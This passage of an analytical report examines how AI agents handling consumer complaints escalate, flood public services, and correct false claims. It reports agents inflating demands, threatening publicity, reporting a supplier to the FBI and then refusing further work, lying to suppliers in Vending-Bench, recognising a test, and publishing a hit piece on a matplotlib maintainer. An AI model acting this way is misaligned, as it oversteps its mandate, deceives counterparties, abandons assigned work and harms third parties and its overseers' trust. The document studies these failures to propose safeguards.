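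That letter demanded $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of machine fees and at least $30,500 for "total business destruction". The total of $30,926.50 was about 113 times the price of the goods. Haiku later raised the demand to $54,520.50 and told an assistant agent to prepare a small claims case, a press release and a social media campaign. The assistant only had tools for jobs like filling the machine, so it could not have carried out these plans.

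Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, earned more on average than any other model in the test, and more than the one person who tried it. But in its shortest run, it also treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. When it could not stock the machine, it wrote to an imaginary executive team and declared the business closed. The $2 daily fee continued, and Sonnet reported it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It then refused to keep running the business, saying that the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

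### How a false belief leads to harsher letters

Backlund and Petersson found the same error behind most of the failed runs. The agent received an email with an expected delivery date and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, although they could still come later in the day. Its attempt to stock the machine then failed. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the arrival notice or checking the stock again.

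Haiku and Sonnet instead looked for someone to blame, then treated whatever happened next as support for their explanation. Haiku's supplier replied, but Haiku called the response "deliberately evasive". A supplier who has sent the goods cannot satisfactorily explain why they never arrived. Sonnet's letters went unanswered, and it cited the silence as its reason for writing to someone more senior.

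Silence is weak evidence that a firm is in the wrong. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a firm owes a refund. Half of firms that owe one ignore the first letter, and so do 40% of firms that don't. After a week of silence, the agent should be

(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 74%

sure. If it sends ten letters and counts each silence as separate evidence, it will reach 96%. But the silences probably share a cause, such as a mailbox that nobody reads, and in that case the last nine add almost nothing.

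An agent's own writing can also push its language to extremes. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines that AI agents ran in technology companies' offices. One agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, had waited about half an hour for staff to respond about customers' refunds when it was writing notes to itself about a "nuclear payment apocalypse". Andon Labs observed that such language tends to grow as models read and answer their own and other models' messages, and that in extreme cases the models stop using their tools efficiently. An agent that drafts a reminder from its last letter may therefore start from that letter's tone, so it should draft from the receipt, the delivery record and the firm's replies instead.

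A larger memory would not have fixed the problem in Vending-Bench. Haiku stopped selling after eight days on average, long before its memory was full. One agent based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from the same kind of mistake. It had declared its business a failure, but hundreds of messages later it reread a delivery email and noticed that it had tried to stock the machine before the delivery date. It tried again, and the machine started selling.

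### What newer models do

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a later, harder version of the test, in which the business runs for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and even a trusted supplier may go bankrupt. Always assuming an innocent explanation would lose money, so the agent has to find out which explanation is true.

The leading models now work steadily through the whole year, but many of them lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in its title deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price.

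Lying has not steadily declined in newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, but a few weeks later Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had told a supplier about a lower quote that did not exist. Models could also succeed without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned an average of $15,515, more than Opus 5.5 ($9,235), Grok 4.7 ($10,537) or GPT-6 Sol ($14,428).

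The instructions probably encourage some of this behaviour, because they tell the model that only its final bank balance counts. A user who types "get my money back" gives an agent a similar goal without saying how to treat the seller.

The test may also be losing its value as a guide to real disputes. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and remembered details from the original paper. It assumed that a supplier's closure was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. However well or badly a model behaves in these conditions, it may act differently when it believes the seller is real.

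### An attack on a software maintainer

The clearest real case of an agent escalating to publicity was a dispute over code. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*).

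In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He had rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and he had set the task aside for beginners who wanted to learn. The maintainers later decided the change was not worth making anyway. The agent had treated a rule about who could contribute as a personal wrong and went public immediately after one refusal.

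About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post without his account or the original discussion. The news site Ars Technica also covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

Shambaugh did not know at the time whether a person had told the agent to retaliate. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment, according to a follow-up post by Shambaugh copied on Longterm Wiki. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Even if the agent acted alone, somebody could have stopped it during that time.

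### Legal limits on persistence

Lawmakers have long had to distinguish firm reminders from harassment. Three existing rules are useful models, although only one is likely to bind a shopper's agent.

| Rule | Limit | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation F | The law presumes harassment if a collector calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or within seven days of speaking to the debtor about it | Debt collectors, mainly firms that collect debts for others |
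| England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 | Nobody may harass a person through repeated conduct if they know, or ought to know, that it is harassment | Everyone, including consumers |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 23 | A platform must suspend, for a reasonable time and after a warning, its handling of notices from anyone who often sends plainly unfounded ones | Online platforms, except small ones |

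Regulation F is the easiest rule to turn into software because it sets a limit of seven calls a week for each debt and a quiet period after each conversation. A person with three debts could still get 21 calls in a week. The limit covers only phone calls. A collector who emails every hour may still break the general ban on harassment, but that ban doesn't set a fixed number of emails.

The English Act sets no such number, but two occasions can be enough. A court asks whether a reasonable person with the same information would see the conduct as harassment. The Act protects only individuals, so a self-employed plumber or a named employee could rely on it, but an airline could not. Automation is not a sure defence. In *Ferguson v. British Gas*, the Court of Appeal let a customer's claim over computer-generated letters go ahead. US states have their own harassment laws, many of which require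 intent to harass or alarm, which a claimant with an honest grievance may lack.

Article 23 binds the platform, but it also affects the sender. The platform must consider both the number of unfounded notices and their share of the sender's total. A sender with 20 unfounded notices out of 1,000 is therefore in a better position than one with 20 out of 25. A deployer could similarly suspend follow-ups for a type of complaint if too many of the first letters turn out to be wrong.

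### A procedure for escalating

Vending-Bench and the attack on Shambaugh suggest six rules that an agent should follow before each new message or harsher step:

1. **Wait until the deadline has passed.** The agent should never shorten a deadline it has already given, unless waiting would cause new harm.
2. **Recheck the belief behind the complaint.** It should look at the original evidence again, not at its own notes, and ask what it would expect to see if the user were mistaken.
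3. **Have a new reason.** A missed deadline, a refusal or a new document is a reason. Another day of silence before the deadline is not.
4. **Keep the demand tied to the loss.** The sum may rise if the user has lost more money, but not because the firm has been slow.
5. **Stay under a cap.** One letter and two reminders is a sensible default for each step, counted across email, web forms and calls.
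6. **Get approval for each new audience.** A regulator, a bank, an employer and the public each need a separate decision by the user.

Following rule 2, Haiku would have checked its stock, which would have ended the dispute. If it had skipped that check, rule 4 would have kept its claim near $272.50, and rule 5 would have kept it from writing to the supplier every day. Rule 6 would have prevented the post about Shambaugh unless the operator wanted it published.

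The cap of three messages is based on a rough calculation. If each message has a 60% chance of reaching someone who will answer, three messages succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), and a fourth raises this by less than four percentage points. If nobody reads the mailbox, a fourth message adds nothing, so the second reminder should go through another of the firm's official channels, such as its complaints form. Answers to the firm's questions should not count toward the cap.

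Some problems are too urgent for the full procedure. A tenant whose heating fails in January needs a reply the same day, and if her messages mention a possible gas leak, the agent should tell her to call the emergency line at once. When a problem is urgent, the agent can shorten the waiting period, but it still needs to check the facts and should explain the urgency in the message.

Some evidence suggests that procedures like this help. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's office that a Claude agent ran with Andon Labs. Making the agent follow procedures, such as double-checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, was among the most effective changes. Adding a second agent as its chief executive helped little, and Anthropic noted that the two shared many blind spots because they used the same underlying model. A second copy of the model may therefore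 repeat a mistake when it reviews a complaint, so checking the delivery page again is better.

An agent should also know whom it is accusing. After an employee at the same shop reported shoplifting, the agent proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it did not know who they were.

The mail tool should enforce the waiting period and the cap, since it can do so by comparing dates and counting messages, without judging who is right. The hold on unapproved messages belongs there too.

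### When to stop

An agent should stop immediately when the user gets what she asked for, when she tells it to stop, when a recheck shows that the claim was wrong, or when the time allowed by her plan runs out. If she has dropped a claim, the agent can send the firm a short note so that the firm doesn't prepare for a lawsuit needlessly.

After a clear refusal, the agent should stop writing to the employee who refused, because sending the same evidence again is unlikely to change the answer. The dispute may not be over, so the agent should show the user the refusal and explain which steps remain. If the firm has sent new evidence, such as a signature, the user should see it before choosing what to do next.

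Some recipients will ask the agent to stop writing. US debt-collection law again offers a model. After a written request to stop, a collector may generally send only a message confirming that it will stop or a notice that it may take, or intends to take, a particular legal step. An agent could similarly send one last message if the user has decided to go to court or to an ombudsman, and nothing more. The user can still sue after the recipient has refused further letters.

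The agent should also consider whether the next step is worth its cost. Suppose attending a small claims hearing means taking a day off work, which would cost the user $150. If she has a 20% chance of recovering $640, the hearing is worth $128 on average, and she would do better to stop. At 60% it is worth $384. Even at 20% she may want to go ahead on principle, and the agent should leave that decision to her.

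Finally, certain patterns should pause the agent until a person has reviewed the case, such as deadlines that get shorter, sums that grow without a new loss, insults, and a sudden search for new recipients. Haiku's run had all four. Software can easily detect the first two by comparing numbers in successive drafts.

### The case for persistence

A user could object that these rules favor the firms that cause the trouble. Many people have written a polite letter, heard nothing and got a refund only after the fifth call. A firm saves money whenever a customer gives up, and if an agent always stops after three messages, the firm could learn to ignore all three.

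AI may make such firms more common. In Vending-Bench 2, Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds while setting a record for profit. A customer's agent could well face a company's agent that has learned that not replying saves the most money.

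Persistence makes an agent valuable, but it should mean taking the dispute to someone with the power to settle it, not repeating the same demand. A firm can filter out repeated emails, but it can't safely ignore a court claim, because in many courts a claimant can win by default if the other side does not respond. People who give up on a complaint usually do so before an ombudsman will accept it. An agent's main advantage is that it remembers the date when the ombudsman will take the case and has the papers ready that morning.

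The cap costs some users money. For a $10 refund, going to a court or regulator may not be worth the effort, and a fourth email might have worked. A deployer could allow more messages when a firm misses a date it promised to reply by, since each broken promise is a new reason to write. It should not lift the cap altogether, because an agent can be certain that a silent firm is dishonest and still be wrong, as Haiku was about its supplier.

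### A calendar for the dishwasher case

The agent sent the user's letter on March 3 and gave the seller 14 days. In this example, she paid by credit card in the United States, and the card company sent the statement showing the charge on February 20. Under federal law, her written dispute must reach the card company within 60 days of that date, by April 21. The calendar below applies if the seller doesn't reply.

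| Date | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| March 3 | Sends the letter that she approved |
| March 4–17 | Sends nothing, but reads replies and answers the seller's questions about the order |
| March 18 | Looks for a refund notice in her mailbox and spam folder, checks the delivery record for changes, and asks her whether she has reached the neighbour. If nothing has changed, sends the first reminder and asks for a reply by March 25 |
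| March 26 | Repeats the checks and sends the last reminder through the seller's complaints form, with a reply date of April 2 |
| April 3 | Repeats the checks, tells her that the reminders have failed, and asks whether she wants to dispute the charge, file in small claims court or stop |
| April 10 | If she has not answered, asks her once more and points out the April 21 deadline |
| April 22 | If she still has not answered, ends the plan, contacts nobody else, and tells her the last date for a court claim |

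She told the seller she intended to go to court, and she still may. But disputing the charge is usually free and could make the court case unnecessary. The agent should not start both at once, because she might then be paid twice for one dishwasher.

The agent should adjust its schedule of reminders when the seller replies. If the seller asks on March 12 for another week to question the driver, the agent can move the first reminder from March 18 to March 25, since the card deadline is almost a month away. If the seller sends a photograph of the box in the neighbour's hallway, the agent should cancel the next reminder and show the photograph to the user.

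## The combined load when many agents complain

In the dishwasher calendar, the agent sends one letter and two reminders over a month, which any seller can handle. A seller with 10,000 unhappy customers could get 30,000 messages in the same month, even if every agent is equally careful.

Suppose 10,000 agents each send one extra follow-up to the same recipient, and an employee needs 15 minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 2,500 staff hours, or just over seven weeks for a team of ten people who each work 35 hours a week. This can happen even though every user has acted reasonably, because no single agent can see the total.

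Delays can also cause more delays. An office that can answer 1,000 letters a week and receives 1,100 falls behind by 100 a week. After 20 weeks it has 2,000 unanswered letters, so a new one waits two weeks. If every agent sends a reminder after 14 days, this 10% shortfall in capacity doubles the incoming messages to about 2,200 a week. The cap on messages per case limits the reminders but not the number of cases.

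Many public services have never had to handle demand from everyone who could use them. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that governments ration demand through processes that are hard to use, often on purpose, and that AI removes this protection.

### Evidence from 84 government services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey so far. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. Its definition of an agent is loose enough to include an ordinary chatbot that can search the web.

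The study covered 13 areas of government, such as tax, benefits and courts, in 12 countries. A language model with web search listed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further model calls gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each. A case had to meet three conditions: AI could plausibly make it easier to send requests to that service, there was evidence that demand had changed in a matching way, and an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change. Only 84 cases, in 11 countries, met all three.

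Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Cases were included only if someone blamed AI, so the 69% does not measure how often AI causes a surge. Officials may also find it more comfortable to blame a backlog on AI than on understaffing. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many independent bodies in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake, but they say their data do not show causation. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

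Requests became longer and more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, reported 55% more cases in 2025 and largely attributed the rise to AI. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

In nearly all of the 84 cases, people had an AI write the text and then submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents using government websites on their own. That may partly be because officials notice odd prose but can't tell when an agent has filled in a web form. The evidence on flooding so far is about chatbots, and can only suggest what might happen when agents also submit the text and follow up.

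### What regulators report

The largest numbers come from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes consumers' complaints on to financial firms. It received 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The CFPB says the increases "coincide" with language models and AI agents that help "bad actors" send duplicate and spurious complaints.

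The report doesn't estimate how many complaints involved AI, and some of the growth has other causes. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Complaints about credit reporting make up 88% of the 2025 total, and the CFPB also blames credit repair companies, which offer to clean up people's credit records. Firms returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, but one credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of them, and it has an interest in how complaints against it are classified.

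Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. It concluded 11,734, only 12% more than in 2024, so it received about 4,400 more cases than it concluded. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* (2026) reports that the Commission's chair, Des Hogan, said many complainants had used AI and that this added to the volume and complexity of their documents. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* notes that the Commission has also warned that AI-generated submissions may be inaccurate.

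In Britain, the evidence is mostly what staff say. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, responds to reports from public bodies that AI is making freedom of information requests more numerous and more complex, and that some requests misquote the law. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes longer complaints to schools, hospitals and public bodies, whose staff say the work keeps them from their main jobs. The blog post *Generative complaints* calls the evidence for AI's role "circumstantial and anecdotal" but says it would be surprising if AI had no effect, which seems a fair reading.

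*The New Pro Se* (2026) scored complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts for features typical of AI writing, such as certain vocabulary. Compared with the years before public AI tools, it found a net increase of 13.9% in flagged complaints where people wrote freely and 4.3% where they filled in a form. The score is a proxy and cannot prove that a given person used AI.

### People who gain from AI help

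Local Government Lawyer, a British legal publication, warns about the strain on public bodies but acknowledges that some of the extra complaints are sound and come from people who used to be deterred by the effort of writing. The best evidence that AI helps these people comes from complaints submitted to the CFPB.

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran an AI detector over 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. The share it classified as probably AI-written had reached 9.8% by the last month. Adoption came earliest in areas where more people speak a language other than English at home. Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, consumers got some form of relief in 49.3% of the probable AI cases and 39.9% of the probable human ones.

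That gap of 9.4 percentage points may partly reflect other differences between people who use AI and people who don't. To account for this, Shin and colleagues used the share of homes in each complainant's postal area that have internet access and the share that speak another language. Both predict whether somebody uses AI, and neither should otherwise affect how a bank answers a complaint. On that assumption, AI help raised the chance of relief by 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9. They found no link between either measure and relief in complaints from before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption. Their results also suggest that people who used AI would have done worse than average without it.

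AI may also have drawn in new complainants with different kinds of cases, and Shin and colleagues could not rule this out from the data. They therefore ran experiments in which ChatGPT edited real complaints for clarity, coherence or professionalism without changing the facts. Participants rated how likely they would be to offer compensation on a scale from 1 to 7. Edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher, both among the general public and among people who had worked in finance. When the edited and original versions were equally long, the gap was 0.17 points.

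The 6.9-point estimate implies that 10,000 consumers who use AI would obtain relief in about 690 more cases than if they had written alone. If each letter took an extra 15 minutes to read, firms would spend about 3.6 more staff hours per additional success. That seems worthwhile if the consumers in those 690 cases deserved relief, which the study did not measure. Relief is also usually something other than money. In 2025 firms paid money in fewer than 1% of the complaints they received through the CFPB and gave other relief, such as correcting a credit record, in 37%.

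The experiments suggest that the gain arose because firms had been turning down sound complaints for being badly written. Research summarised in Ballard Spahr's *The hidden costs of financial services* (2025) also found that pressure from the regulator increased compensation mainly for better-off consumers, and that the ability to argue one's own case matters a great deal. AI can narrow the gap between people who can argue their case well and people who can't. But the advantage may shrink once most complaints are polished, and firms may have learned to give polished letters less weight since the data ended in March 2024.

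### Fees, limits and other responses

A recipient can make complaining harder or get better at handling complaints. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit government response in 56% of their cases. AI tools were the most common response (21 cases), followed by obstacles such as fees or access limits (14) and small changes to the service (13). The researchers did not measure how well any of these worked.

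| Response | What it can achieve | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Deters trivial and repeated claims quickly | People with little money, and anyone whose sound claim is worth less than the fee |
| Limits per person | Stops one sender from filing hundreds of claims | People with several real grievances, and charities that complain for many clients |
| Identity checks | Exposes invented complainants and makes limits enforceable | People without the right documents, and those who need to stay anonymous |
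| More staff | Lets a person read every complaint | Taxpayers or customers, who pay for it |
| AI triage | Sorts long letters at almost any volume | People with unusual cases that the software misreads |

The right way to handle a surge of complaints depends on how many people are behind it. A limit on complaints per person nearly solves the problem if 50 people send 200 each, but removes nothing if 10,000 people send one each. It also doesn't restrict the length of a complaint, so someone could still send a 4,000-page letter.

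An agency with a payment system can introduce fees in weeks, which makes them attractive. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing AI-generated ones. But a $20 fee makes a $15 claim not worth filing and does little to deter a $5,000 one, even if it is very weak. Refunding the fee when a complaint succeeds would help, but people would still need $20 to file.

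Identity checks work better for complaints sent by agents than tests meant to keep software out, such as picture puzzles, which AI can now solve. Tying each complaint to a real person lets people use agents but stops one operator from posing as thousands of people. The CFPB plans new authentication measures. Inspectors who rely on anonymous tips would lose some of them if identity checks were required, so services that need such tips should keep a way to submit them anonymously.

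AI triage shifts the burden of errors onto complainants. If an agency receives 100,000 sound complaints and its software rejects 2% of them, 2,000 people are turned away, many of whom will not know why. The software could also repeat the bias towards well-written complaints. Shin and colleagues suggest checking whether firms treat complaints with similar facts alike, and an agency could test its own software the same way. It would be safer to let the software summarise letters and group duplicates, and to leave rejections to a person.

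Schmitz and colleagues expect agencies to cope, but fear that they will resort to fees and similar obstacles because nothing else works fast enough once a surge has begun. They recommend that governments identify now which services are exposed, connect those services to digital identity systems and establish which responses are legal. Shorter, more structured forms would also help, although some people's problems will not fit them. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators build AI writing help into their complaint websites, so that people without their own AI tools benefit too.

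### What an agent can do about it

**Agents should write briefly.** *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection commissioners advise complainants to "submit something short and to the point". If 10,000 letters each take five minutes to read instead of 15, staff save about 1,670 hours. Agents should put the reference number, the problem and the request in the first few lines and attach the evidence. This also helps the user, because a busy employee is less likely to miss the main point.

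**Agents should use the proper channel.** In 2025 the CFPB referred 3% of complaints to other regulators and found another 7% not actionable. Together these came to more than 600,000 complaints. The CFPB now directs people to dispute an error with the credit reporting agency before complaining to it. An agent can look up such rules in seconds. If it also copies in the chief executive and two regulators "to be safe", four offices, including the original recipient, open a file on the same complaint.

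Agents should avoid sending duplicate complaints. In 2025, firms returned about 302,200 complaints to the CFPB as duplicates of ones they had already answered. Before writing, an agent should search the user's sent mail for an earlier complaint and ask whether she has already complained by phone. Any follow-up should quote the existing case number.

The deployer can spot duplicate complaints that no single agent can. If an airline cancels a flight and 150 passengers use the same app, the app could send the airline one message with the shared facts and a list of the passengers who agreed to join. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), the British civic technology charity mySociety favours collective approaches like this over many separate ones. The charity also points out that as AI use grows, the number of submissions becomes a weaker sign of how strongly people feel.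 A hundred reworded versions of one objection should therefore count for little, and an agent should not produce them.

Suppose a shop overcharges a user by $2, and its staff time costs $30 an hour. Fifteen minutes spent reading her complaint costs the shop $7.50, almost four times what she lost. The agent should tell her that such a small claim is probably not worth pursuing. If she insists, it can send one short message and not follow up.

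Small losses can still matter in total. If a firm wrongly takes $2 from each of a million customers and every agent ignores it, the firm keeps $2 million unchallenged. When the deployer sees the same overcharge across many users and those users agree to share their details, one well-documented report to a regulator would be more effective than thousands of refund requests.

Dropping trivial claims is the only one of these habits that requires the user to give something up, and she may reasonably wonder why she should if other people's agents keep pursuing theirs. An agent that dropped her claim without telling her, to spare the shop, would be disloyal. The deployer should therefore apply the same published rule to every user and let each user make the final decision about her own claim.

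The dishwasher letter is already only a few lines long. The second reminder goes through the seller's complaints form, which could open a new case by accident, so the reminder should quote order 48213 and the date of the first letter. If the deployer finds 40 other buyers whose deliveries the same seller left with neighbours, it could ask all of them, including her, whether they want to make a joint report to a consumer protection agency. She can join the report and still claim her own $640.

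## Correcting a wrong claim and deciding who answers for it

On April 3, the dishwasher buyer tells the agent to dispute the $640 charge, and it files the dispute with her card company on April 6. Three days later, her neighbour comes home from six weeks abroad and mentions a dishwasher in her own garage. The agent has asked the seller for a refund three times, and neither the seller nor the card company knows that the machine has turned up.

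### Repairing the mistake

A withdrawal tells everyone who received a wrong claim that it no longer stands. It is the central step in a longer repair:

1. Halt every pending message about the claim. The mail tool should do this, because a reminder may already be in its queue.
2. Tell the user what has come to light. She may have an explanation, or she may need to do something herself, such as return a refund.
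3. Withdraw the claim from everyone who received it, through the same channels.
4. Explain exactly what was wrong and what is still true.
5. Keep the original messages, the new evidence and the withdrawal.
6. Offer to make good any cost that the mistake caused, once whoever would pay has agreed.

The agent should search all its messages for the wrong claim, since a wrong date could be in a letter, a complaints form and a report to a regulator. Recipients also pass complaints on. If a seller forwarded one to its delivery company, a driver may be facing questions from a manager the agent has never written to, so the agent should ask the seller to forward the withdrawal too.

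If the user made the accusation in a review, she should post a correction in the same place, because deleting the review would leave earlier readers misinformed. She cannot call off a police report, but she should tell the police that she was mistaken.

Confirming an error can take days, and in that time an employer might suspend someone over the claim. If waiting could do serious harm, the agent should ask the recipient to pause, then send the full withdrawal once it has confirmed the error. The plan that the user approves at the start should permit corrections, so that the agent can send them even when she can't be reached.

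In the dishwasher case, the user is at home and approves this message to the seller:

> The messages of March 3, 18 and 26 about order 48213 requested a $640 refund for a dishwasher that the buyer did not have. Your delivery record was correct. A neighbour accepted the dishwasher and told the buyer about it on April 9. The buyer withdraws her refund request and will not file in small claims court. She has asked her card company to close the dispute of April 6. If you sent the complaint to your delivery company, please forward this message to them. The buyer did not agree to a delivery next door, but she is not asking for anything further.

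The last sentence is there because a withdrawal should not concede more than the facts require. The seller promised in its terms to deliver to her home, so if she had paid someone $60 to carry the machine back from the garage, she might still have a claim for that.

If the card company has already credited her $640, she has to let it take the money back. Suppose the seller's bank also charged the seller $20 for handling the dispute. The agent should tell her about the fee, but she could fairly decline to pay it, because the seller left the machine with someone she had not chosen and ignored three requests for proof. But if the agent overlooked a note from the neighbour in her mailbox, the deployer should pay the $20.

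The deployer should also look for the same mistake elsewhere. An agent that reads a courier's code for "left with neighbour" as "lost" has probably done so for other users, and each letter containing that mistake needs its own withdrawal.

### If the user forbids the correction

Suppose instead that the card company has credited the $640 and the user tells the agent to keep quiet. She now has the dishwasher and the money, and the card company is relying on a statement the agent sent.

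The agent must not send anything more in support of the claim. It should tell her that it won't, and warn her that keeping the money could be fraud. It is much less clear whether the agent may contact the card company against her orders. She gave it access to her mailbox so that it would work for her, and people would hide things from an agent that might report them. The agent could also be wrong, since the machine in the garage might be the neighbour's own. Neither OpenAI's 2025 rule against acting as an enforcer of the law nor Anthropic's rule against deception clearly covers a statement that was honest when made but later turned out to be false.

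Lawyers have a partial answer. Under the comments to the ABA's Model Rules, a lawyer whose client is using the lawyer's work for fraud must stop acting for that client. The lawyer may also need to disavow a document to the other side, and can do so without explaining why. An agent could likewise write, "This agent no longer acts for the buyer on order 48213 and no longer stands by its messages about that order." The card company will probably guess what happened, so the notice does put her at some disadvantage, but it reveals nothing from her mailbox.

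The deployer should describe this notice to users before they send a first letter, so that anyone who dislikes it can write their own letter. An employee of the deployer should decide whether to send the notice, because the agent has already been wrong once about the same facts. That employee may have to go further if silence could ruin somebody, for example if the police are questioning a driver about a theft that never happened. A user who only asked a chatbot for a draft and sent it herself made the statement, so correcting it is up to her.

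### Companies that blamed the software

Lisa Ferguson moved her gas supply from British Gas to another company in May 2006. Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009) recounts that in August British Gas started sending her bills, along with letters threatening to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit reference agencies. The letters continued for about six months. According to Collins, a writer for *Solicitors Journal*, she complained and received assurances that they would stop, but they kept coming. The billing system did not carry out what British Gas staff had promised, which is a good reason to begin any correction with the tool that sends the messages.

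Ferguson sued British Gas under the Protection from Harassment Act, seeking £10,000 for distress, anxiety and expenses, according to the New Law Journal. British Gas asked the courts to throw out her claim before trial, but the Court of Appeal refused in February 2009, in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*. Lord Justice Jacob said the company was in effect arguing that such treatment was fine "at least if it is all just done by computer". He answered that real people program the computer and a real person reads the letters. Regan's *Strange but true* reports that the court was equally unimpressed by the argument that the letters could not have troubled her because she knew she owed nothing.

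The ruling let the claim go ahead but did not decide whether British Gas had harassed her. Jacob also accepted that only grave conduct counts as harassment, so one mistaken letter from an agent would not qualify.

Air Canada tried a similar defence for its website's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to the real policy, which ruled out discounts after the trip. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not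 taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

A year earlier, an Air Canada employee had admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the airline did not pay Moffatt the difference in fares. A deployer that fixes its agent but leaves the injured person to sue has only partly corrected the mistake. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision does not bind other courts.

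California has written the same idea into law. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else. The section creates no new right to compensation, so the recipient of a false letter still has to prove a claim under some other law. The ban also applies to a consumer whose agent sent the letter, because she used AI.

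Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. (He is not the gas customer of the same surname.) He objected to the idea that AI agents "break loose" and have desires of their own. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, quotes him as saying that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences. The comparison works when an agent does what somebody told it to do. But if a user types "get my money back" and the agent reports a shopkeeper to the police, it is hard to say whether the user or the deployer wielded the hammer.

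The chairman's remarks indicate how the FTC may use its powers, though they are not law. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR after a series of security incidents. But under the same chairman, the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews. Holland & Knight (2026) conclude from this and other cases that the FTC will pursue false statements about AI products, but will not broadly restrict a tool merely because someone could misuse it. The FTC would therefore probably act against a company whose agent could write false accusations only if the agent had already done real damage or the company had advertised it dishonestly.

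### What a wronged recipient could claim

British Gas and Air Canada were answering for their own software. The law is less clear when a consumer's agent wrongs a stranger. Suppose a user gets food poisoning from a café, and her agent confuses it with another café that has a similar name. The agent complains to the food hall where the wrong café rents a stall, and the hall ends that café's lease.

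| Area of law | Who might pay | What the café would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The user | The complaint counts as hers | If she never approved it, her instruction may not have reached that far |
| Negligence | The user, deployer or developer | One of them owed the café reasonable care and did not take it | Courts rarely compensate purely financial losses between strangers |
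| Defamation | The user, perhaps the deployer | A false statement to the food hall damaged its reputation | The law often protects honest complaints to someone with a proper interest in them |
| Product liability | The deployer or developer | A defect in the agent caused the loss | The law mainly covers injuries and damaged property |
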